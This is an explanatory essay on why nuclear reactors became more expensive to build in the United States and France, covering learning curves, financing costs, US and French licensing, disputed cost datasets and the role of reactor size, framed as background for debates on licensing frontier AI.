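# Why nuclear power became more expensive to build: unit size, regulation or custom design, and what it implies for licensing frontier AI

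## Learning curves, construction costs and how reactors are licensed

The United States and France built most of their nuclear reactors between the late 1960s and the 1990s. In both countries, the cost per kilowatt of new capacity rose as they built more, even after adjusting for inflation. Most manufactured technologies have become cheaper as production grew, and solar panels became far cheaper. Engineers and economists call the nuclear pattern "negative learning" and have argued for decades about what caused it. The main proposed causes are the size and complexity of the plants, safety regulation, and designing each plant largely from scratch.

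The argument also matters for whether governments should license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If licensing pushed nuclear power towards fewer, larger and more expensive projects, it might do the same to AI development. The comparison is much weaker if something else caused that shift in nuclear power.

### Learning curves

A learning curve relates the cost of a unit to the number of units that producers have already made. The usual form is a power law:

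C = a·x^(−b)

Here C is the cost of one unit (for power plants, usually one kilowatt of capacity), x is cumulative production, a is the cost when x equals 1, and b sets how steeply cost changes. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b) whatever the starting point, so the step from 10 units to 20 changes cost in the same proportion as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling:

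learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20 percent, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. A product that starts at $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three, when cumulative production has grown eightfold.

The formula also allows cost to rise. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115 percent from the construction costs of 107 US nuclear plants. A negative learning rate means that cost rises with experience, and it can go below −100 percent because a cost can more than double. Setting 1 − 2^(−b) equal to −1.15 gives 2^(−b) = 2.15 and b of about −1.1, so each doubling of cumulative US capacity was accompanied by a 2.15-fold increase in cost. At that rate, the $100 product costs $215 after one doubling, $462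 after two and $994 after three, whereas a 20 percent learning rate would have roughly halved its cost after three doublings.

Planners still assume that costs will fall. They usually distinguish a first-of-a-kind plant, the first of a given design, from an nth-of-a-kind plant, a later one that should benefit from repetition. The published nuclear learning rates that Eash-Gates and colleagues collected range from 1 to 10 percent, with small factory-built reactors at the top. One international guideline for advanced reactors sets the rate at 6 percent once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design. At that rate, three doublings would cut the cost by 17 percent.

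Analysts of power plants often measure experience, the x in the learning curve, in cumulative megawatts. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* that this combines building more units with building bigger ones. Ten 500-megawatt reactors have the same total capacity as five 1,000-megawatt reactors, but they give a builder twice as many units to learn from. Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculate a "descaled" learning rate, which counts units instead of megawatts. The choice of measure matters in any industry whose units grew as it expanded, and US reactors became much larger.

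A learning rate of −115 percent means that costs rose as the industry gained experience, but it does not show that experience caused the increase. During the same years, regulators wrote more rules and utilities ordered larger plants. Either change could have produced a negative rate even while construction crews were getting better at their work. Experience might also have raised costs directly, for instance if running plants exposed faults that designers then had to guard against in later ones. The curve alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

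In *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1980s study of plants begun between 1966 and 1977, the Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of industry experience. It could not, because both had increased so steadily over time. It used the date construction started to represent both, and warned that if experience had lowered costs, its figures would understate how much regulation had added.

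The evidence is also geographically limited. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that the older literature drew almost entirely on the United States and France. Data from two countries are a weak basis for the claim, made by many critics of nuclear power, that rising costs are intrinsic to the technology.

### Real prices, overnight cost and interest

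Comparing the cost of a plant from 1968 with one from 1978 requires adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices roughly doubled during the 1970s, so if the price of a plant in current dollars also doubled, its real cost, measured in the money of a single year, had not risen. The Energy Information Administration valued all the land, labor, materials and equipment that went into a plant at 1982 prices, so a higher real cost meant that the plant used more of them.

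Financing also complicates cost comparisons. A utility borrows or raises money years before its plant sells any electricity, and the interest that builds up before then, called interest during construction, depends on how long the work takes and on the lenders' terms. To compare plants without this effect, analysts use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder could finish it in one night and no interest built up.

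Suppose that a plant has an overnight cost of $4,500 per kilowatt, that capital costs 7 percent a year, and that the owner spends the money in equal installments at the start of each year. If construction takes five years, the first installment accrues five years of interest and the last accrues one, bringing the total to about $5,540 per kilowatt. If the project slips by five years and the same spending is spread over ten, the total rises to about $6,650. On a 1,000-megawatt plant that is an extra $1.1 billion, or 20 percent, although the owner has bought no more steel or labor and the overnight cost is still $4,500 per kilowatt. A table in *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, shows the same result as shares of the total cost, with interest making up 18.7 percent for the five-year build and 32.4 percent for the ten-year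 one. With capital at 10 percent, the shares are 25.5 and 43 percent.

The NEA notes that crews and heavy cranes cost money while they stand idle, so in practice a late plant tends to have a higher overnight cost as well. In the American data, a 1 percent longer construction period was associated with a 1.2 percent higher real overnight cost, other things being equal. Analysts at the Energy Information Administration treated construction time as a stand-in for problems they could not measure, rather than as a cause of higher costs. These problems included design changes, safety retrofits, the firing and rehiring of workers, and poor morale on sites where work dragged on. A longer project also leaves more time for the rules to change before it is finished. On this reading, a shorter schedule would lower overnight costs only if the builder fixed whatever was causing the delays.

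### What a reactor is, and why building it costs so much

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from fuel held in a thick steel vessel. In the most common type, the pressurized water reactor, the hot water from the vessel passes through heat exchangers and boils a separate supply of water, whose steam spins a turbine and generator. Much of the turbine hall resembles a coal plant's, but the nuclear side has its own pumps, piping, instruments and emergency systems. A massive reinforced-concrete building, the containment, encloses the reactor as a last barrier against a release of radioactive material.

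Operators can stop fission, the splitting of atoms, within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. But the radioactive fragments left behind keep giving off decay heat long after shutdown, so the fuel still needs cooling when the plant is producing no power. If a coolant pipe bursts or the water supply fails, the fuel can grow hot enough to melt. In 1979 about half of the core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Designers must therefore provide cooling that keeps working even after serious damage to the plant. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists this requirement among the heavy contributors to construction cost.

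The reactor is a small part of the cost of building a nuclear plant. Cost accountants divide construction spending into direct costs (materials, equipment and the labor to install them) and indirect costs (engineering, supervision, administration and temporary site facilities). In a 1980 Department of Energy breakdown for a hypothetical 1,100-megawatt plant, reproduced by IFP, the reactor, the turbine equipment and the structures each accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the cost before financing, and indirect costs accounted for about a third. Engineering design alone cost nearly as much as the reactor. A site of this kind can employ up to 5,000 construction workers at a time to assemble tens of thousands of components.

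A nuclear plant costs little to run once it is built. In MIT's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026), the nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno puts construction at 65 to 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, operation and maintenance at another 20 percent, and fuel at less than 10 percent. A gas plant is cheap to build, and most of its cost is fuel. At a 7 percent annual cost of capital, the NEA puts investment at 72 percent of the total cost for nuclear power and about 19 percent for gas. The nuclear share varies with the cost of capital, but investment is the largest cost under any ordinary assumption.

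A rise in construction cost therefore passes almost directly into the price of power. If capital makes up 70 percent of the cost of electricity, tripling the construction cost raises the total by 140 percent. The owner saves little by switching the plant off when electricity prices are low, because most of the money was spent on building it, whereas the owner of a gas plant saves the cost of the fuel.

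### Licensing in the United States and France

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the first US regulator of civilian reactors. Congress created it in 1946 and made commercial nuclear power possible with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the 1954 act assigned the AEC both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics in the 1960s charged that the safety rules were too weak, and by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the AEC that year. The NRC took over regulation and began work on January 19, 1975.

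Both agencies licensed plants in two steps, under rules known as Part 50. A utility first applied for a construction permit. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes what this involves today: a safety analysis report from the applicant, a staff review of the site and the design, a separate review by an independent committee of experts, an environmental assessment, and a mandatory public hearing before a three-member board. During construction, the utility applied for an operating license, which it needed before it could load fuel. That application described the final design, and members of the public whose interests were affected could ask for another hearing.

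The arrangement let utilities start building early, because they needed only a general description of the reactor at the permit stage and could work out the details during construction. It also left them with uncertainty. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) explains that decisions at the operating-license stage might force extensive retrofits of a plant that was already substantially complete. The regulator can also order a backfit, which is a change to a plant it has already approved. The present rule allows this if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if its benefits justify the cost.

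In 1989 the NRC added an alternative, Part 52, under which a company can get a single combined license to build and operate a plant. The license lists in advance the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. A reactor vendor can also have a standard design certified once and then use it at many sites. This moves the risk earlier but doesn't remove it. A certified design tends to be fixed before anyone has built it, so changes to fix problems found on site may need new approval. An applicant may also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tests, analyses and documents before it knows whether the regulator will accept the design. All the reactors of the main American building period went through the two-step process, while Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, completed in 2023 and 2024, used the combined license.

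A third licensing route, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Applicants who choose it use risk analysis to show that they meet safety criteria that do not assume a light-water design. The NRC then proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing in a 553-page document, as Patel (2026) reported in July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

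In France one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered the reactors, designed the plants around them, coordinated construction and ran the plants afterwards. In the United States dozens of private and public utilities ordered plants from several competing vendors, and many hired an outside firm, called an architect-engineer, to handle the overall design and coordinate construction. The French government authorized each installation by decree, and during the main building period the safety regulator was a small service inside the industry ministry. The regulator and EDF dealt with each other continuously over long series of similar plants. Outside parties had much less opportunity than in the United States to contest a project through hearings and courts.

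### Lumpy and granular technologies

Reactors also differ from most products in the size of the smallest useful purchase. Wilson and colleagues call a technology granular if it comes in small, cheap units that buyers can add one at a time, and lumpy if it comes in large, costly units that buyers can't usefully divide. They measure this by a unit's capacity in megawatts or its price in dollars. Producers usually expand a granular technology by making more of the same unit, but are more likely to expand a lumpy one by making each unit bigger. The terms describe a scale, with a solar panel near the granular end, a large reactor near the lumpy end, and a wind turbine somewhere between.

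One of the three main explanations for the rise in reactor costs is that reactors were lumpy, meaning large, complex and mostly built on site, which gave the industry few chances to repeat its work and made each project harder to manage. The second is that regulators added safety requirements and kept changing them during construction, which added materials, paperwork and rework. The third is that utilities and their contractors customized designs so often that hardly anyone built the same plant enough times to get better at it. These explanations differ mainly in emphasis, because each problem can make the others worse. A bigger unit takes longer to build, which leaves more time for new rules, and a new rule can force changes to a plant that was meant to copy the last one.

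## What the American and French cost records show

Much of the later work on American reactor costs draws on data that Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman assembled. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), they calculated the busbar cost for each of 99 US reactors. This is the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, operation and fuel. Koomey and Hultman wanted to check analysts' forecasts for a new generation of reactors. Some forecasts assumed much lower construction costs and shorter construction times than the historical medians. They argued that anyone who departs so far from past experience should justify doing so.

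### How much American costs rose

In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) used Koomey and Hultman's online appendix of construction costs to put American and French overnight costs on one scale, in 2010 euros. The cheapest American reactor in their sample was Turkey Point 3 in Florida, completed in 1972 at about €600 per kilowatt. The most expensive was Shoreham on Long Island, completed in 1989 at about €8,500 per kilowatt, roughly 14 times as much.

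*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) gives a much smaller multiple for the United States, with the last reactor costing 7 times as much as the first. The two multiples are compatible because the earlier one compares the cheapest reactor with the most expensive, while this one compares the first with the last. Shoreham was not the last American reactor, and it never entered commercial service.

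A cost multiple based on two reactors also reflects the peculiarities of those two, and American plants varied enormously. Among the reactors completed in 1986, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found costs of €2,000 per kilowatt at Catawba 2 in South Carolina and €6,250 at Hope Creek in New Jersey. Compared with Turkey Point 3, costs had therefore risen by a factor of 3.3 at Catawba 2 and 10.4 at Hope Creek. Some builders still did well late in the period. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute.

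Comparing groups of plants reduces this problem. Ted Nordhaus reports in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that the median cost of US plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident was 2.8 times the median for those finished before it. This multiple is lower partly because costs were already rising before the accident, so the earlier group's median is well above the cost of its cheapest plants. A fitted learning rate, such as the −115 percent that Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated, uses every plant and depends less on the first and last.

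The increase is large on all of these measures. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, charts 91 American reactors by the date construction began. Costs and construction times both climb sharply among the plants that were under construction in 1979, reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars and 13 to 17 years. At 2010 exchange rates, that cost is close to the €8,500 for Shoreham. Construction times rose less than costs did. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel report times ranging from 5 years for Vermont Yankee to 23.3 years for Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, a factor of almost 5.

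### Inferring French costs from annual spending

France published no comparable record until 2000. Before then, researchers relied on official cost projections, which hardly circulated outside the industry, and EDF kept its own figures as a commercial secret. In 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin commissioned a study of the economics of the whole nuclear industry. One of its appendices listed EDF's annual spending on reactor construction, which totalled 480 billion francs at 1998 prices, but did not give the cost of any single reactor.

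Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, inferred costs per kilowatt from these annual totals. (PWR stands for pressurized water reactor, the type that EDF built throughout the program.) The basic idea is to divide a year's spending by the capacity that the money bought. Since a reactor takes five years or more to build, Grubler counted only the fraction of each reactor that EDF paid for in that year:

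cost per kilowatt in year t = S(t) / [f₁(t)·K₁ + f₂(t)·K₂ + …]

Here S(t) is EDF's construction spending in year t, K₁ is the capacity of the first reactor under construction, and f₁(t) is the share of that reactor's cost that falls in year t. The other terms are the same quantities for the other reactors. If EDF is building three 900-megawatt reactors, and 10, 20 and 30 percent of their respective costs fall in a given year, together they count as 540 megawatts. If EDF spends 2.7 billion francs that year, the inferred cost is 5,000 francs per kilowatt.

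EDF had not published the yearly shares, so Grubler had to assume them. In his preferred version, spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls, a pattern he took from EDF's projections and from actual spending at one plant, Tricastin. He ran 24 scenarios, combining four spending patterns, three dates for the end of construction and two sources for the annual totals. The patterns included a flat one and an inverted one that he considered unrealistic and used only as tests. The dates were the first sustained chain reaction, the first connection to the grid, and the start of commercial operation.

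Grubler's best estimate was that real costs rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. He put the last four reactors, which used a new French design called the N4, at about 14,500 francs per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times the 1974 figure. He considered the result robust because the multiple stayed between 3 and 4.2 across all 24 scenarios.

Construction also slowed. The first six reactors, known as the CP0 series, took an average of 63 months from the start of construction to the first grid connection, and the N4s took 126. Part of the delay was deliberate, because France had ordered more capacity than it needed and EDF spread the remaining work over more years after 1981 to keep its workforce and suppliers together. Even so, Grubler put the average for the whole French program at 76 months, compared with 108 in the American sample. About three-quarters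 of French reactors took less than seven years to build, compared with fewer than 35 percent of American ones.

Grubler's estimate was weakest for the earliest and latest years, the ones a first-to-last comparison uses. The method divides by the capacity under construction, so its results are erratic when that capacity is small. Grubler judged them reasonable for 1974 to 1990. He averaged the results for the years after 1990 into a single figure, which he assigned to 1995, and treated the years before 1974 the same way. He also assumed that spending on the first reactors began a year before construction officially started, because they otherwise came out implausibly expensive.

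Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, gave smaller multiples. Excluding the N4 reactors, he found costs rose from about 4,000 to 10,000 francs per kilowatt, a factor of 2.5. Adding three of the four N4s brought the factor close to 3. He left out the fourth, Civaux 2, for which his method gave 20,200 francs per kilowatt, with a possible range from 10,100 to 20,900.

### The audit court's figures

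In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, published the construction costs of all 58 reactors at the prime minister's request. EDF had built its reactors in pairs, and the court gave one figure for each pair. These were accounting figures for particular plants, so nobody needed to guess how EDF had spread its spending over the years.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared the new figures with Grubler's and found that his estimates were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. On his figures, costs grew by an average of 8.97 percent a year and rose by a factor of 3.5 from the first reactor to the last. On the court's figures, they grew by 3.76 percent a year and rose by a factor of 1.5.

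The growth rates and the multiples are inconsistent. The first pair entered service in 1978 and the last in 2002. Over those 24 years, growth of 3.76 percent a year would multiply costs by 2.4, and growth of 8.97 percent would multiply them by almost 8. A 1.5-fold increase over the same period would require steady growth of only about 1.7 percent a year. The published rates are probably simple averages of year-to-year changes, which overstate growth when costs fluctuate.

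The factor of 1.5 also depends on which plant one counts as the last. Fessenheim 1 and 2, the first pair, cost €836 per kilowatt in 2010 euros. Civaux 1 and 2, the second plant of the N4 design, completed in 2002, cost €1,251, which gives the 1.5. But Chooz 1 and 2, the first N4 plant, completed in 2000, cost €1,635, and ending the comparison there gives a factor of 2.0. Civaux also cost less per kilowatt than the much older Paluel 1 and 2, which were completed in 1985 and cost €1,531.

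Averages for each series of reactors depend less on any single plant. In the table below, the franc figures are Grubler's later estimates. The euro figures are averages of the court's costs for pairs of reactors, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reproduce them.

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Construction time (months) | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kW) | Audit court (2010 euros per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
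| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 4,900 | 874 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 5,500 | 1,066 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 6,500 | 1,124 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 6,900 | 1,276 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 8,400 | 1,219 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,443 |

Costs rose by 41 percent from the CP0 series to the P4 series on Grubler's estimates, and by 46 percent on the court's figures. Grubler also cites a 1980s source that put the increase between 1974 and 1984 at 50 percent. These figures are good evidence that costs had risen by about half by the mid-1980s.

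Grubler and the court disagree about the last 16 reactors. Grubler estimated that the P'4 series cost 22 percent more than the P4 series, whereas the court's figures show it was slightly cheaper. Grubler's figures imply that the N4 series cost 2.2 to 2.7 times as much as the CP0 series, and the court's imply 1.7 times. His largest error was on Civaux 2, which he estimated to be the most expensive reactor in France by a wide margin. In the court's accounts, the Civaux pair cost 24 percent less per kilowatt than the Chooz pair. Civaux 2 was the last reactor of the program to be finished, so his method probably assigned it most of what EDF was still spending in the late 1990s.

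### What the court left out

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the reactor costs in the court's report, which total €73 billion, arbitrarily exclude €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating expenses. Analysts elsewhere normally count these as part of the overnight cost. Grubler has an interest in the matter, since the court's data displaced his own estimate, but the objection is sound because overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, and that would still include engineering.

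EDF seems to have spent this €10 billion unevenly across the fleet. If it had spent the money evenly, adding it back would raise every plant's cost by about 14 percent and leave the trend unchanged. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained the engineering costs from EDF and added them back. In their figures, French costs range from €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 at Chooz in 2000, a factor of 2.4. Including engineering costs raised the Chooz figure by about 35 percent, from €1,635, as one would expect for the first plant of a new design.

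One detail in these figures must be wrong. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel name Tricastin 3 and 4 as the pair that cost €920, but the earlier paper lists the same pair at €1,247 without engineering costs, which can only raise the total. The €920 may belong to Gravelines 1 and 2, completed in 1980 and the cheapest pair in the earlier table at €822. If only the name is wrong, the factor of 2.4 hardly changes.

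Interest explains more of the gap between the French estimates. The 480 billion francs that Grubler divided among the reactors included interest during construction, whereas the court's plant figures are overnight costs, which exclude it. His multiple therefore reflects longer construction times as well as any rise in the cost of the work. In the earlier worked example, doubling the construction time from five years to ten added 20 percent to the total cost, and French construction times also doubled. The example's 7 percent interest rate is reasonable for France, because EDF reported €23 billion of interest on €83 billion of construction, or 28 percent, which is what the example gives for a six-year project.

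Applying that 20 percent to the overnight factor of 2.4 gives about 2.9, so a comparison that ends at Chooz and includes engineering and interest is close to the factor of 3 in Grubler's later summary and not far below his original 3.5. A comparison that ends at Civaux and excludes both costs gives 1.5. Most of the difference between the two published multiples therefore comes from which plant is last and which costs are included, and the rest comes from errors in Grubler's allocation of spending. For the N4 series as a whole, 3.5 is too high, because Civaux cost much less than Chooz.

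### The dispute over seven countries

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for a much larger group of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. These were 58 percent of all the reactors that had been built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power. Its summary of the study describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much less in many other countries, and in some countries and periods they fell. The authors concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology."

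Writing for a general audience in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus made the stronger claim that the evidence for dramatic escalation came entirely from the United States. French overnight costs more than doubled between the cheapest plant and Chooz when engineering is included, so whether his claim holds for France depends on what counts as dramatic.

Koomey and colleagues criticized the study in the journal that had published it, as did Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied to both groups in 2017.

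Both groups objected first to the use of overnight costs. Koomey and colleagues see no economic basis for comparing reactors without counting the cost of capital and construction time. Long construction is inherent to reactors because they are large, complex and mostly built on site. Gilbert and colleagues add that the 2016 study itself put interest at an average of 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor, and at 12 to 54 percent under reasonable assumptions. In their view, these figures contradict the study's reason for leaving interest out, which was that interest costs vary less than construction costs.

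Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, reply that financing terms and economic conditions differ so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure any trend in construction itself. Whether to include interest depends on the question. An investor has to pay it, and a utility that took twice as long to build its last reactors had a more expensive program whatever the overnight cost. Someone who wants to know whether builders got better or worse at their work needs to remove the effect of high interest rates, such as those of 1981. But leaving out all interest hides the part of the increase that came from slower construction. A fairer comparison would apply the same real interest rate to every plant over its actual construction time.

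Gilbert and colleagues also cite cost overruns, the difference between a project's budget and its final cost. In a sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent went over budget, and the median overrun was 65 percent. Lovering and colleagues rightly object in their 2017 reply that this confuses the trend in actual costs with the accuracy of estimates. Overruns matter greatly to a lender, but they do not measure learning, because a reactor can go far over budget and still cost less than the one before it.

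The critics' objections to the data are harder to dismiss. The 2016 study's French figures, taken from the audit court, leave out engineering costs. Koomey and colleagues say the study understated construction costs by €33 billion, counting only €73 billion of a €106 billion total. Of that gap, €23 billion is interest, which an overnight cost excludes by definition. The other €10 billion is an error even on the study's own terms, and it lowered the study's estimate of French overnight costs by 12 percent.

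For the United States, the 2016 study added demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s and the "turnkey" plants begun between 1964 and 1967, which vendors sold complete at an agreed price. Koomey and Hultman had left out both groups in 2007. Costs per kilowatt fell within each group, so including them adds a decline before the later rise. Koomey and colleagues consider the demonstration plants almost irrelevant to modern reactors, because the largest had a capacity of only a couple of hundred megawatts and the technology was different. The turnkey plants had capacities of 600 to 800 megawatts, and Koomey and colleagues say their lessons are unclear without further study.

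The early plants belong in a complete history of the technology, and they show that American costs did not rise from the beginning. But costs often fall between a new technology's tiny prototypes and its first commercial plants, and that decline does not offset the later rise, when utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers. An average over both periods would hide the shift from falling to rising costs.

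The South Korean figures matter most to the argument because South Korea is the only country in the study where costs fell continuously. They came from the national nuclear utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the number of Korean reactors in the study varied between 24 and 28 from passage to passage, although the country had only 24 in 2014. Some of the figures were therefore probably estimates for unfinished plants, which the study's own rules excluded. These problems make the Korean decline less certain than the American increase, which rests on better-documented costs, but they do not show that the decline is false.

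Koomey and colleagues also complained that they could not check the dataset because its authors had not released it. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the figures for download, but they do not include an audit of the Korean utility. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the dataset's costs are not adjusted for differences in wages, materials prices and exchange rates, so a country's rising costs may partly reflect more expensive labor.

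### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer on the central point than their language suggests. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus wrote, in a passage their critics quote, that nuclear power has no single learning rate and that costs depend on the regional, historical and institutional setting. Koomey and colleagues agree that no single cost trend fits all reactors, and they criticize the 2016 study for combining countries in its charts as if one did. They reject the impression that escalation was confined to one country. They say that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where overnight costs fell over time, excluding demonstration and turnkey plants.

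IFP reads the same data similarly, finding that costs in most of the countries rose into the 1980s and then leveled off, and that the American increase was especially bad. Nordhaus has since moved partly toward this view. In the later Breakthrough Institute article, he writes that construction costs in France rose with each new class of reactor, though more slowly than in the United States. The court's averages also rise with each new class, except for a slight dip from the P4 to the P'4 series.

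No one in this debate disputes that American costs rose steeply among plants begun from the late 1960s on. French costs also rose, by a disputed factor of between 1.5 and roughly 3, even though France had one builder, a few standard designs and little public opposition that could stop a project. A cause found only in the United States therefore cannot explain both increases, but it might explain why the American one was so much larger.

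## The case that large, complex units caused the rise

American and French reactors had different kinds of owners, regulators and contractors, but in both countries they kept getting bigger. American plants grew from the 200 to 600 megawatts common in the 1950s and 1960s to as much as 1,300 megawatts, and French ones from 900 megawatts to 1,300 and then about 1,450. Size is therefore an obvious candidate for a shared cause. On this view, the complexity and long construction times of large reactors added more to their cost than engineers expected size to save.

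### Why engineers expected bigger reactors to be cheaper

Engineers expected economies of scale, meaning a lower cost per unit of capacity in a bigger plant. A tank that holds twice as much needs only about 59 percent more steel wall, because its surface grows more slowly than its volume. Phung (1987), in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics*, gives the general rule:

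K = a + b·Yⁿ

Here K is the cost of the plant, Y is its capacity, a is the cost that does not depend on size, b is a constant, and n is the scale exponent. If a is small, each doubling of capacity multiplies the cost per kilowatt by 2^(n−1), so an exponent of 1 means no saving. In most of the engineering studies that Phung compiled, the estimated exponent is 0.4 to 0.6 for nuclear plants of 400 to 1,000 megawatts. At 0.5, a plant twice as big costs 41 percent more in total and 29 percent less per kilowatt.

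Past experience suggested that larger plants would lower costs. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Reactors also became cheaper per kilowatt as builders moved on from small demonstration plants.

The savings that engineers expected from larger units mostly did not appear in statistical studies of finished nuclear plants. Phung's explanation is that the engineers had counted equipment, labor and engineering, while the statistics also included the costs of regulation and delay. The exponent that relates a whole plant's cost to its size is roughly the average of the exponents for its parts, weighted by their shares of the cost. In Phung's example, financing grows from 15 to 50 percent of the total, and the overall exponent rises from 0.55 to 0.76. Doubling the size of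 the plant then saves 15 percent per kilowatt instead of 27 percent.

That would shrink the saving but not reverse it. Bigger plants cost more per kilowatt only if some part of the cost grows faster than capacity.

### How a bigger reactor could cost more

One possible cause of the rise is the plant's internal complexity. The 900-megawatt French reactors circulate their cooling water through three loops, each with its own pump and steam generator, and the 1,300-megawatt ones have four. A larger core also gives off more decay heat after shutdown, so it needs more emergency cooling. According to *Economy of Scale?*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, the cost of emergency cooling systems seems to have risen faster than plant capacity, once the burden of regulation is included.

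Larger components also require more work on a crowded site, where more crews have to wait for one another. The Energy Information Administration noted that engineering estimates left out human factors such as the extra management a larger project needs and the lower morale it can suffer. Larger projects also take longer, which exposes them to more changes in the rules.

Builders also get less practice when units are large. France built 24 reactors of 1,300 megawatts or more. The same capacity in 900-megawatt units would have required about 35 reactors, all close to a design that EDF had already built 34 times.

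Finally, a delay to a large unit ties up more money. At the $4,500 per kilowatt and 7 percent cost of capital used in the earlier example, a 1,300-megawatt reactor costs $5.9 billion before interest. A year's delay when it is nearly finished adds about $410 million. If the owner had built four 325-megawatt units instead and only the last was late, the delay would cost about $100 million, and the owner would already be selling electricity from the other three.

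### Why France built bigger reactors

EDF chose the 1,300-megawatt design mainly to save money. Grubler recounts that the program's first reactor, at Fessenheim, took two years longer to build than planned, and that official cost projections began to rise. EDF hoped economies of scale would offset the increase, so it ordered the larger design under license from the American company Westinghouse, which had also licensed the 900-megawatt one. Because rising costs were one reason EDF built bigger reactors, it is harder to argue that reactor size caused the rise.

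The last step, to the N4, had more to do with industrial policy. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state nuclear research agency, wanted an entirely French reactor. Officials argued that it would be safer and easier to export, because the Westinghouse license had initially required American government approval for exports. The N4's digital control system gave serious trouble, and a design flaw in the piping led to a large leak in 1998. The two reactors at Chooz took 12 years to reach their first chain reaction and another three or four to enter commercial operation. France exported nine reactors, all of the original 900-megawatt type.

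Costs rose even in France, which had central control, stable rules and standard designs. Grubler therefore argues that the industry should stop blaming public opposition and uncertain regulation and ask whether the technology itself is the cause. He describes reactors as "large-scale, lumpy, and requiring a formidable ability to manage complexity." These features leave few chances to learn by repetition, so builders look for savings in larger units, which add more complexity.

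Grubler attributes the cost increase only partly to the move to 1,300 megawatts. He gives more weight to the redesign that replaced Westinghouse features with French ones, and the most to the N4. He also mentions the slower construction schedules after 1981. In his account, EDF wanted more output from each unit, equipment makers wanted more French components, and the CEA wanted technological leadership. He accepts that the new designs were safer, but says safety was never a main reason for the changes and probably contributed little to the increase.

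The audit court's figures, published after Grubler's study, support only part of this account. The table below compares the average cost of successive series, using the figures as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reproduce them.

| Step | Change in reactor size | Change in cost per kW |
|---|---|---|
| CP0 to CP2 | none | +29% |
| CP2 to P4 | +44% | +14% |
| P4 to P'4 | none | −4% |
| P'4 to N4 | +12% | +18% |

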